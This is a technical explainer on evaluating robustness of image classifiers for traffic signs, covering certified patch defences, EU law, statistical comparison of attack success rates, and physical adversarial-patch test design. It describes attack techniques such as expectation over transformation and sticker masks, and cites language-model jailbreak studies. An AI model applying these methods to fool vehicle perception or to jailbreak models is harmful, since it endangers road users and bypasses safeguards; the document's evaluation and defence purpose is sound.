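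The certificate applies to g, whose exact output is also unknown, so in use the system labels a limited number of noisy copies and abstains if the counts for the two leading labels are too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker may also be able to cause abstentions without leaving the certified radius by bringing the leading label's probability close to one half, and an abstention may still be a problem for a car at a stop sign.

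More noise allows a larger certified radius but obscures more of the image. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 12 per cent at 3.0, using the best noise level for each radius. Clean accuracy at those noise levels was 67, 57 and 44 per cent.

These radii are all far too small to cover a sticker. If a 5 × 5 pixel sticker changes each of its 75 colour values by 100 steps, the ℓ2 size of the change is 3.4, about ten times the radius of 0.32. A proof of robustness to stickers therefore has to use a different set of permitted changes.

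### Two masks against one patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against an attacker who can put anything inside one square patch, anywhere in the image. The defender must know an upper limit on the patch's size but does not need to know its position. The defence hides parts of the image behind blank masks, arranged so that at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it is.

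If the patch is p pixels wide and the masks are s pixels apart, each mask must be p + s − 1 pixels wide to leave no gap. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image, which is 2 per cent of the area, a six-by-six grid needs masks 64 pixels wide at steps of 33. The defence then works as follows:

1. Label the image 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every possible second mask. If the label stays the same throughout, return it.
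3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

To certify a test image, the evaluator covers the clean version with every pair of masks and with each mask alone, which produces 666 masked images. If the classifier labels them all correctly, no single patch within the size limit can make the defence return a wrong label.

The proof follows the three steps. In step 1, one of the masks hides the patch and leaves an image that the classifier is known to label correctly, so the 36 labels cannot all be the same wrong one. In step 2, a wrong minority label fails the test because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. If the majority label is wrong, the mask that hides the patch produces the right label as a minority label. That label passes the test because the patch is already hidden, so the defence returns it before reaching step 3.

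The guarantee covers only the stated size and number of patches, so the proof no longer applies if the real patch is larger than the defender assumed. Xiang and colleagues showed how to extend the guarantee to two patches and to rectangles, but certified accuracy was lower. On 500 ImageNet images, it was 63.2 per cent against one square covering 2 per cent of the image and 45.8 per cent against two squares of 1 per cent each. For a single patch covering 1 per cent of the image, it was 68.2 per cent against a square and 49.8 per cent against any rectangle of that area.

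### Recent certified accuracies

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) still described PatchCleanser as the best method of its kind for images with a single label. PatchCleanser's usual setting took 0.67 seconds per image, and a setting that took 0.08 seconds reduced certified accuracy from 62.2 to 44.3 per cent. To save computation, *PatchCURE* (2023) adapts double masking so that it can also run on a network's intermediate values.

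*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 75.5 per cent on ImageNet for a 2 per cent patch, with only one round of masking. Each possible patch is covered by six different masks. When the masked images get different labels, the defence returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. The paper's theorems concern how many masks it takes to cover a patch, but coverage alone does not make this voting rule safe. Suppose there are 100 masks and the six that hide the patch give the correct label, "stop". If the attacker's patch leaves one other masked image labelled "stop" and turns the remaining 93 into "speed limit", no label appears exactly six times, so the defence returns "speed limit". Until someone proves that an attacker can't arrange this, the 75.5 per cent is not a guaranteed lower bound, whereas PatchCleanser's figures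 are.

Traffic signs are harder to certify than ordinary photographs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 images of German signs with patches covering 2.4 per cent of the image. With ordinary training, it certified only 1.7 per cent of images for a small network and 4.8 per cent for a larger one. A single mask over the centre can hide the digits, making signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike. The small network's error was about 3 per cent with one mask at the border of the image, but between 50 and 59 per cent with any one of the four masks over the centre. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit images with this network.

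Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent. The proof remains valid after this training, but the paper says the training forces the network to rely on cues away from the centre. If some of those cues are specific to these photographs, the network may do worse on other roads.

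The defence kept 85.7 per cent of the larger network's labels correct under an attack with real digital patches. The attack targeted the undefended network, so a stronger attack might lower this figure. True accuracy against patches of this size lies between 60.0 and 85.7 per cent on these images.

PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean image with a known label, but in use, a car's camera may record a sign that already has a sticker on it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proved that earlier masking defences can't certify such an image if the sticker fools the underlying classifier. The unmasked image gets the wrong label and the image with the sticker hidden gets the right one, so the labels never all agree. The defence may well return the right label, but the car can't determine whether the guarantee applies.

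MRCert uses up to four masks to certify patched images as well as clean ones. On ImageNet, it guarantees both the correct label and a certificate, before and after an attack, for 38.7 per cent of images against a 16-pixel patch and 15.6 per cent against a 32-pixel patch. The guarantee assumes that the camera image is clean except for at most one added patch.

The table gives results for the main methods in per cent. The certified accuracy is for clean test images, as in PatchCleanser.

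| Defence | Test images | Patch area | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 1% | 84.1 | 66.4 |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 3% | 83.8 | 59.0 |
| PatchCURE, as tested by Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 2% | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| MRCert | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3 | 39.5 |
| PatchCleanser, ordinary training | German signs | 2.4% | 96.1 | 4.8 |
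| PatchCleanser, mask-aware training | German signs | 2.4% | 93.7 | 60.0 |

### From a square of pixels to a printed sticker

A patch certificate carries over to the physical world better than a small-norm certificate because it covers any pattern inside the square. The proof therefore still holds when faded ink, the wrong shade of red or glare on the sticker makes the patch differ from the attacker's file, and a better printer does not help the attacker.

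The proof requires everything outside the square to match a clean image that the evaluator has certified. A real sticker can break this condition by casting a shadow on the rest of the sign. A bright sticker may also cause the camera to shorten its exposure, which darkens the whole picture. Noise removal and compression mix neighbouring pixels, so some of the sticker's colour can spread past its edge. Leaving a margin around the patch when choosing the mask size deals with this spread, but not with a change in exposure.

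Physical size also matters, because a certificate limits the patch in pixels, and a sticker covers more pixels as the car approaches. If a model takes in the whole camera frame and a sticker is 20 pixels wide at 20 metres, it is 40 pixels wide at 10 metres. A certificate for 32-pixel patches therefore no longer applies once the car is closer than 12.5 metres. A model that receives a cropped sign, rescaled to a fixed size, mostly avoids this problem because the sticker always covers about the same share of the sign. But the crop usually comes from a detector, and if the sticker shifts the detector's box, every pixel in the crop changes.

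A certified accuracy of 60 per cent means that the check succeeded on 60 per cent of the test photographs. It doesn't show that a particular sign at dusk, in rain or behind a branch would pass, and Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee individual images in the wild. How well the score estimates performance on the road depends on how closely the test photographs match conditions there. Saxena and colleagues used only digital patches and leave physical stickers to future work.

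### Proofs for rotation, scaling and camera motion

Moving the camera can change pixel values by far more than a norm budget allows. If a 32 × 32 colour image is black on the left and white on the right, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 96 values from one extreme to the other, an ℓ2 change of 9.8. A person would barely notice the shift, but it is about 30 times the certified radius of 0.32.

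The alternative is to define the permitted set by the movement itself. A rotation varies only one number, the angle. A bound-based verifier can compute the range of values each pixel takes as the angle goes from, say, −5 to 5 degrees, and pass those ranges through the network. Because the ranges treat pixels as independent, they include many images that no rotation would produce, so the verifier usually has to split the angle range into narrow intervals and prove each one separately. Testing a few hundred individual angles would not be a proof, because the label could change between them.

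Smoothing can also certify robustness to shifts of the image. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about the classifier, so the noise can be added to the image's position instead of its pixel values. If the classifier gives the same label on at least 90 per cent of random shifts with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction, the same formula gives a certified radius of 3 × 1.28, or 3.8 pixels.

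This is exact only if movements add up, so that a shift of two pixels followed by one of three equals a shift of five. Rotations of a digital image don't quite add up, because each one calculates new pixel values from neighbouring pixels and loses the corners. Turning an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 therefore gives a slightly different picture from turning it by 15. Scaling has the same problem, since shrinking an image discards detail that enlarging it can't restore. A valid proof must also bound these errors.

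Robustness to camera motion is even harder to prove, because moving the camera sideways shifts near objects more than distant ones and uncovers background that isn't in the original photograph. The verifier therefore needs a three-dimensional model of the scene, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

A certificate for a sticker seen from a moving car would have to cover every combination of permitted pattern and camera angle. Separate proofs about patches and camera angles don't automatically provide this. PatchCleanser's proof covers every pattern, but only for the fixed image that the evaluator checked.

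### What European law requires

The main European law on official certification of AI is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (quoted here from artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The Act uses "robustness" more broadly than machine-learning researchers do. It applies the term to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers may achieve robustness with backup or fail-safe plans. The article's next paragraph, on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks. It requires systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs, and lists adversarial examples among the weaknesses that providers must address where appropriate.

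Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify a norm, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, and it doesn't require a mathematical proof or a test with printed patches. Providers must state their system's accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to report robust accuracy. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, was written partly to inform that work.

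These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by Annex I, section A, of the Act.

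Technical standards could supply the missing metric. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has listed in its Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had completed one harmonised standard by October 2026, with the others still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies the completed standard as EN 18286:2026, which covers providers' quality management. No harmonised standard under the Act therefore sets a robustness metric for image models or requires a physical attack test.

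The Act treats road vehicles separately. As adopted in 2024, it lists vehicle-approval laws in section B of Annex I, and Article 2 exempts the AI systems they cover from most of the Act's provisions, including Article 15. The Act instead amends the vehicle laws, including Regulations (EU) 2018/858 and 2019/2144, according to its full title as reprinted by the law firm VdA. The amendments require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. The August 2028 date therefore doesn't by itself make Article 15 apply to cars.

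The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, require physical driving tests. But the 2022 text sets no threshold for the robust accuracy or attack success rate of the camera's image model, and its driving scenarios do not include adversarial patches. Approval is therefore evidence about how a vehicle drives in the tested traffic situations, but gives little direct evidence about how it responds to a sign altered to fool the camera.

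## Comparing two results and stating their uncertainty

People mostly use robustness figures to make comparisons, such as between two models or between a new attack and an old one. A gap between two figures may reflect a real difference, but it may also come from how the evaluators ran the tests or which images happened to be in the sample.

### What has to match

Two robust accuracies, or two attack success rates, are comparable if their tests match on every point in the table except the one under study.

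| Must be the same | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Any wrong label in one test, a chosen label in the other |
| Test inputs | CIFAR-10 images against ImageNet images |
| Perturbation budget | 8/255 against 4/255 |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full access to the model against access to a substitute |
| Number of tries | One try per image against the best of ten |
| Success rule | A detector's box overlaps too little against no box at all |
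| Denominator | All images against only those the model first got right |

The heading of RobustBench's main leaderboard gives three of these: the dataset (CIFAR-10), the perturbation budget (ℓ∞ = 8/255) and the attack type (untargeted). Separate papers often have less in common. Cinà and colleagues point out that some report success rates at a fixed budget and others only the median perturbation size, and neither figure can be calculated from the other.

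When two results are close, small differences in how they were measured can distort the comparison. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* proposes a new final layer for robust classifiers and reports that it raised the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 model from 74.1 to 76.4 per cent. The leaderboard lists the original model at 73.71 per cent, measured with a longer attack on more images. Comparing 76.4 with the leaderboard's figure would credit the new layer with 2.7 points instead of 2.3. The paper avoids this error by testing both versions itself.

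The table omits the attack program because the same program can be strong against one defence and weak against another, as the MeanSparse results show. A fair comparison gives both attackers the same knowledge and uses the strongest attack available against each defence.

### The quantity behind a success rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal drawn at random from a stated distribution. To define that probability, evaluators must specify what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and what resources and limits the attacker works under. For an image classifier, success could mean a wrong label, the goals could involve photographs of a certain kind, and the attacker could have white-box access and a set budget.

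A comparison of two rates is sound if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two population quantities are worth comparing. In a medical example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a new treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. That would not show that the new treatment is better, however many patients were in the trial. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own population quantity.

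Their cases come from jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. One study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for an older one. But it collected 392 responses per request with the new method and kept the most promising, while it collected only one with the older method. The comparison is not coherent because the two rates estimate different quantities.

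Another study failed on validity. It reported how often models complied with forbidden requests about political activities. But when Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests against the policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule, so a model that answered those two hadn't failed. Image benchmarks have a milder version of this problem because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels.

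The argument applies only to rates, because a single successful attack proves that a model can fail, whatever population the attacked input came from. For rates, the hard part is often naming the population. CIFAR-10's test images may represent other small pictures collected in the same way, but not what a car's camera sees.

### Ten tries instead of one

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

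1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 10 per cent and K = 10, this is 65 per cent. With p = 1 per cent and the 392 tries of the jailbreaking study, it is 98 per cent. An evaluator can therefore greatly raise a success rate by allowing more tries, without improving the attack.

An attack's average success rate on one try isn't enough to predict its rate over ten. Suppose single tries succeed 10 per cent of the time against each of two models. Against the first, every input has a 10 per cent chance of success, so ten tries raise the rate to 65 per cent. Against the second, one input in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, so the rate stays at 10 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in a language model. Across most of the model's settings, the one-try rate stayed near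 20 per cent, but the best-of-49 rate rose when a setting gave more requests a small chance of success.

An ordinary image classifier gives the same file the same label every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. Extra tries help an attacker who restarts the search from new random points, faces a defence that adds random noise, or shows a camera the same sign many times. Evaluators who record the outcome of every try can later report both the one-try and best-of-ten success rates, but they can't recover the one-try rate from a best-of-ten total alone.

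### When a program decides what counts as success

In a classification test, a program only has to compare two labels. Deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful takes judgement, and evaluators usually leave it to another language model. Let TPR be the share of real successes that this judge recognises, FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, and α the true success rate. On average, the measured rate is then

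TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50 per cent and the judge is right about 80 per cent of each model's answers. The measured rates are nevertheless 46 and 60 per cent, a difference due entirely to the judge's errors. These figures imply that, for the first model, the judge recognises 76 per cent of successes and wrongly counts 16 per cent of failures as successes, against 90 and 30 per cent for the second.

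An evaluator who knows both error rates can reverse the formula:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second model, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50 per cent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and also account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which evaluators must estimate from human-labelled answers. If people label 100 real successes and 100 real failures, the paper's variance formula gives the corrected 50 per cent an uncertainty of about nine points either way, no matter how many answers the judge scores.

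False alarms also accumulate over repeated tries. A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one of a hundred such answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 6,642 answers. In one of its comparisons, an attack that relies on many tries had the highest raw success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. The paper also concludes that judges do little better than chance, but this probably doesn't hold for all answers, because people labelled only those that another judge had already flagged. That left out the plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

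### The interval for a proportion

Even a valid measurement depends on which images are in the sample. If a model labels a proportion p of n independent test images correctly under attack, the usual 95 per cent interval, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it, is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For the leading CIFAR-10 model, p is 0.7371 and n is 10,000, so the interval is 73.71 per cent plus or minus about 0.9 points. The margin would be 2.7 points with 1,000 images and 8.6 points with 100. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many images.

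The 7,371 correct labels are an exact count for the 10,000 test images. The interval estimates the robust accuracy that the same attack would give over the whole population the test images come from. About 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain that value.

### Two models on the same images

The second-placed CIFAR-10 model has a best known robust accuracy of 73.10 per cent, 0.61 points below the leader. Its own interval is also about 0.9 points either way, so the two overlap heavily. But overlapping intervals don't settle the question, because both models faced the same images. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores, and much of that shared luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) expresses this as

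Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The more the two models succeed and fail on the same images, the larger the covariance and the smaller the uncertainty of the gap.

When results are scored right or wrong, only the images that exactly one model gets right matter to the comparison. Let b be the number that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. If the first model leads by 0.61 points on 10,000 images, b − c is 61, but b + c could be anywhere from 61 to 9,999.

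| Images on which only one model is right | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| 201 | 0.33 to 0.89 |
| 2,001 | −0.27 to 1.49 |
| 3,905, as expected if the models' errors were unrelated | −0.61 to 1.83 |

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives the statistic for McNemar's test as (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. A gap of 61 images is therefore significant if the models disagree on 968 images or fewer. The second model is the first with MeanSparse added, so they may well agree on most images, but to confirm this from more than the two totals, developers would have to publish the result for each image.

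The same test casts doubt on the smallest gain in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from 42.7 to 43.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. This gain amounts to about ten images on a quarter of the test set. It would be significant only if the two versions disagreed on 26 images or fewer. The paper's main results include no intervals or paired tests.

Comparing more models produces more false alarms. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally robust, about two pairs would still appear significantly different at the 5 per cent threshold by chance. The guardrail study therefore divided the threshold by 45, a method called the Bonferroni correction, and required a p-value below 0.0011 for each pair.

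### Small samples and zero successes

Physical tests have far fewer trials than digital ones, and tests with whole vehicles may have only three runs per condition. The usual 95 per cent interval is unreliable with so few trials. If an attack fails in all three runs, the measured success rate p is zero and the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the attack is certain never to work. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which, even with 100 test items, this interval contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time.

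For zero successes, an exact upper limit follows from asking how high the true success rate could be before n failures in a row became too unlikely. If the rate is u, the chance of n independent failures is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all without success | One-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
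| 300 | 1.0% |

An attack that fails in all three runs could therefore still be one that works more often than not. By symmetry, three successes in three runs put the lower limit on the success rate at only 37 per cent. Even the clearest possible contrast, in which the vehicle fails in all three runs with the altered sign and in none of three runs without it, is weak evidence that the alteration has an effect. If it had no effect and three of the six runs were going to fail anyway, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three were runs with the altered sign.

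When some trials succeed, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 18 successes in 20 trials, the usual formula gives 77 to 103 per cent, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval is 70 to 97 per cent.

### Frames from one video

The formula assumes independent trials, but frames from the same video are not independent. A ten-second video at 30 frames per second contains 300 frames. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car moves less than half a metre between frames, and every frame shows the same printed sticker on the same sign in much the same light. Filming at 60 frames per second would double the number of frames but add almost no information. So even if the detector finds the stop sign in all 300 frames, the last row of the table does not justify concluding that the attack works at most 1 per cent of the time.

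The design effect measures this loss. If each video supplies m frames and ρ is the correlation between results from the same video, the variance of the average is larger than for independent frames by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on mathematics questions for a language model, many of which were variants of one template. Over repeated draws, scores on 100 questions from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants from each of ten templates it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time. The correlation was about 0.74. If frames were equally alike, 300 frames from ten videos would be worth about 13 independent ones. (Frames may be more or less alike than these questions, so a physical test needs its own estimate.)

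Evaluators can avoid estimating ρ by counting each video as one trial. If no frame in any of ten videos shows a success, the upper limit on the share of videos with a success is 26 per cent, not 1 per cent. For a single video it is 95 per cent. No statistical adjustment can correct a one-video test, because one video contains no information about how much results vary between videos. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, applies the same principle to repeated runs. It ran every attack three times on up to 713 images, took the majority result for each image, and calculated its intervals from the number of images, not runs.

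### Errors that more data can't reduce

All these intervals describe only chance variation in the sample. A weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high, and testing more images doesn't reduce that error. Croce and Hein re-tested a CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 66.9 per cent. On 10,000 images, the interval around that figure would have been about 0.9 points either way. AutoAttack lowered it to 26.93 per cent, a fall of more than 40 times that margin.

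A margin of error also doesn't account for a threat model that doesn't fit the real attacker. The leading model's 73.71 per cent, plus or minus 0.9 points, is a precise estimate of its accuracy against an attacker who stays within 8/255. A bold sticker exceeds that budget, and the model's accuracy against stickers could lie far outside the interval in either direction.

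## Designing a physical test

To find out how a model responds to a bold sticker, someone has to put one in front of a camera. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, divide a physical attack into four steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor and attacking the model with the result. An attack can fail at any of these steps, so evaluators who don't control them can't tell a robust model from a bad printer. A sound test proceeds in this order:

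1. State what the attacker may place and where.
2. Make the object.
3. Fix the camera and the processing of its images.
4. Choose the distances, angles, light and motion.
5. Photograph matched controls.
6. Score each condition separately before averaging.

Some papers call their patches physical without taking these steps. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes "physically realizable" patches against language models that interpret driving scenes, and reports a success rate of 40.3 per cent against GPT-4o. That rate comes from 992 existing driving photographs with the patch inserted by computer, so it measures a digital attack confined to places where a real patch could go.

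### What the attacker may place

In a physical test, a description of the adversarial object replaces the perturbation budget. It should give the size and number of patches, the surface they go on and whether they may cover lettering. A patch's size in pixels changes as the camera approaches, so *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of patches on road signs, sets sizes in inches: 10 × 10, 10 × 20, or two patches of 10 × 20.

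A patch's size in inches doesn't determine how much of a sign it covers. American stop signs are 24, 36 or 48 inches wide, so a 10 × 10 inch patch covers about 21, 9 or 5 per cent of the sign. Evaluators should report this percentage as well as the patch's size.

The attacker must also choose a pattern before the test begins. For each type of sign, Hingun and colleagues built a patch using five images and kept the rest for testing. An evaluator who prints twenty patches and reports the one that did best in the test photographs overstates its success rate, because it did best partly by chance.

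### Making a patch that survives the camera

A weak patch makes a model look safe, just as a weak digital attack does. An ordinary gradient attack optimises one exact image, but turning the camera by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel value. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by introducing expectation over transformation (EOT), which attackers later used against random defences. If x is the original pattern, y\* the target label and T a distribution of simulated views, EOT looks for the altered pattern x′ that

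maximises E[ log P(y\* | t(x′)) ] while keeping E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] below ε, where t is drawn from T

Each t is one simulated view, such as a rotation with dimmer light. P is the probability that the model gives the target label to that view, and d measures how different the altered object looks from the original. Each optimization step follows the gradient averaged over a batch of views.

Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from straight ahead and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.6 from both. The average log probabilities are −2.31 and −0.51, so the second pattern scores higher under EOT, even though the first is more effective from straight ahead.

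Athalye and colleagues tested the method on two 3D-printed objects, a turtle with "rifle" as its target label and a baseball with "espresso". They simulated every rotation, brightness from half to double, errors in the printed colours and camera noise. The classifier labelled 82 of 100 photographs of the turtle as "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label and labelled 2 correctly. For the baseball, the counts were 59, 31 and 10. The classifier labelled unaltered prints correctly every time.

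Expectation over transformation (EOT) gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution, and a wider distribution usually requires a more visible perturbation. A patch may fail in fog because its designer never simulated fog. Evaluators should therefore publish the simulated ranges and check that these ranges cover the test conditions.

Two further terms help the pattern survive printing and photography. The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer can't reproduce:

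NPS = Σ over patch colours c of [ Π over printable colours q of |c − q| ]

The product is zero if c matches any printable colour. For example, if a printer can produce only greys of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a grey of 0.5 in the patch adds nothing to the score, but one of 0.3 adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.024.

Total variation (TV) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels:

TV = Σᵢⱼ √( (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

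If we leave out the last row and column, a 10 × 10 patch with one black half and one white half has a total variation (TV) of 9, while a black-and-white checkerboard has a TV of about 115. The checkerboard would turn grey at a distance, because the camera averages neighbouring colours when the patch covers few pixels. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by building patches from small regions of uniform colour. In its digital tests, the TV term made almost no difference to the attack, so any benefit would have to show up in photographs.

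### Camera and viewing conditions

The evaluator should use the camera of the system under test, with its normal exposure, compression, cropping and resizing. Adjusting any of these by hand for each photograph gives the attacker help they would not have on the road. Saving the original recordings lets others run a different model on them later.

A physical test should cover the distances, angles and lighting in which the system will work. A fixed camera lets testers set positions exactly, but a moving one adds blur and changes in exposure, so a good test includes both.

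Bagley and colleagues designed a repeatable physical test for person detectors. They put a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The camera recorded from 2 to 9 metres away, up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. The screen can switch patches without anything moving, so each patch is tested under the same conditions. But a screen emits light instead of reflecting it as paper does, so this set-up doesn't test the effects of ink, glare or creases.

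The trained patches generally had less effect as the camera moved away, but their effect spiked sharply at some distances. Someone testing at only two or three distances could easily miss such a spike or mistake it for the general level.

### Controls and attack gain

A detector may miss a distant sign at dusk even when nothing is stuck to it. Attack gain corrects for this by subtracting the failure rate without the attack from the rate with it, under the same conditions. If the model fails on 60 per cent of photographs with the patch and 45 per cent without, the attack gain is 15 percentage points. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) calculates it separately for each range of distances and angles.

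The gain doesn't determine the conditional attack success rate, because a patch may also correct some errors by chance. Suppose a model first gets 55 signs right in 100 matched pairs of photographs. A gain of 15 points could then come from 15 new failures, a conditional rate of 27 per cent, or from 20 new failures and 5 corrections, a rate of 36 per cent. The gain also has a ceiling, because a model that already fails 90 per cent of the time can't get more than 10 points worse. A report should therefore give both failure rates beside the gain.

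Any sticker hides part of the sign, so a clean sign isn't enough of a control. The evaluator should also photograph the sign with a harmless patch of the same size in the same place, either a plain colour or random noise. If the model fails on 45 per cent of photographs of the clean sign, 52 per cent with the harmless patch and 60 per cent with the adversarial patch, then 7 points of the 15-point increase come from covering the sign and 8 from the adversarial pattern. Someone worried about vandalism may care about the full increase, but only the 8 points support a claim that the pattern itself fools the model.

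Bagley and colleagues' digital results show how much this control can matter. They measured average precision for detecting people, treating each detector's clean output as the truth, so every detector started at 100. Random noise lowered YOLOv2's score to 92, and an older adversarial patch lowered it to 25. The scores for DETR, another detector, were 78 and 51. Noise alone accounted for nearly half of DETR's loss under the patch, but only about a tenth of YOLOv2's.

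The third control is a digital version of the same attack. The evaluator inserts the patch file into the clean photograph, matching the real patch's position, size and angle. If the digital patch works and the printed one doesn't, printing, lighting or the camera caused the failure. If both fail, the pattern was too weak for that view or the model was robust to it.

Only a fixed camera can produce exact pairs of images with and without the perturbation. Two drives past a sign never produce the same frames, so the evaluator has to compare failure rates within short distance ranges.

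### The road-sign experiments

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the early dispute over whether physical attacks work. Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that some adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed. Lu and colleagues replied in 2017 that such attacks were hard to achieve under realistic changes of view. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues gave the best-known answer in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018.

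They began by searching for the parts of a stop sign where changes affected the classifier most. They then restricted the attack to those parts with a mask M, shaped to look like graffiti, and chose the change δ that minimised

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*) ]

The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets its weight. The last term is EOT written as a loss to minimise, where Tᵢ fits the stickers to the sign's position in image xᵢ. The images included real photographs of signs, taken from different distances and angles, and simulated variations.

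The test had two stages. In the first, a fixed camera photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the target label to the altered sign and the right label to a clean sign photographed from the same position. In the second, a phone mounted on a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour filmed the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) away until the car passed it. The researchers ran the classifier on every tenth frame.

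They attacked two classifiers they had trained themselves, LISA-CNN on American signs and GTSRB-CNN on mostly German ones. The table gives the share of images that received the target label.

| Attack | Classifier | Fixed positions | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 67% | not tested |
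| Abstract black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |
| Altered arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | 73% | not tested |

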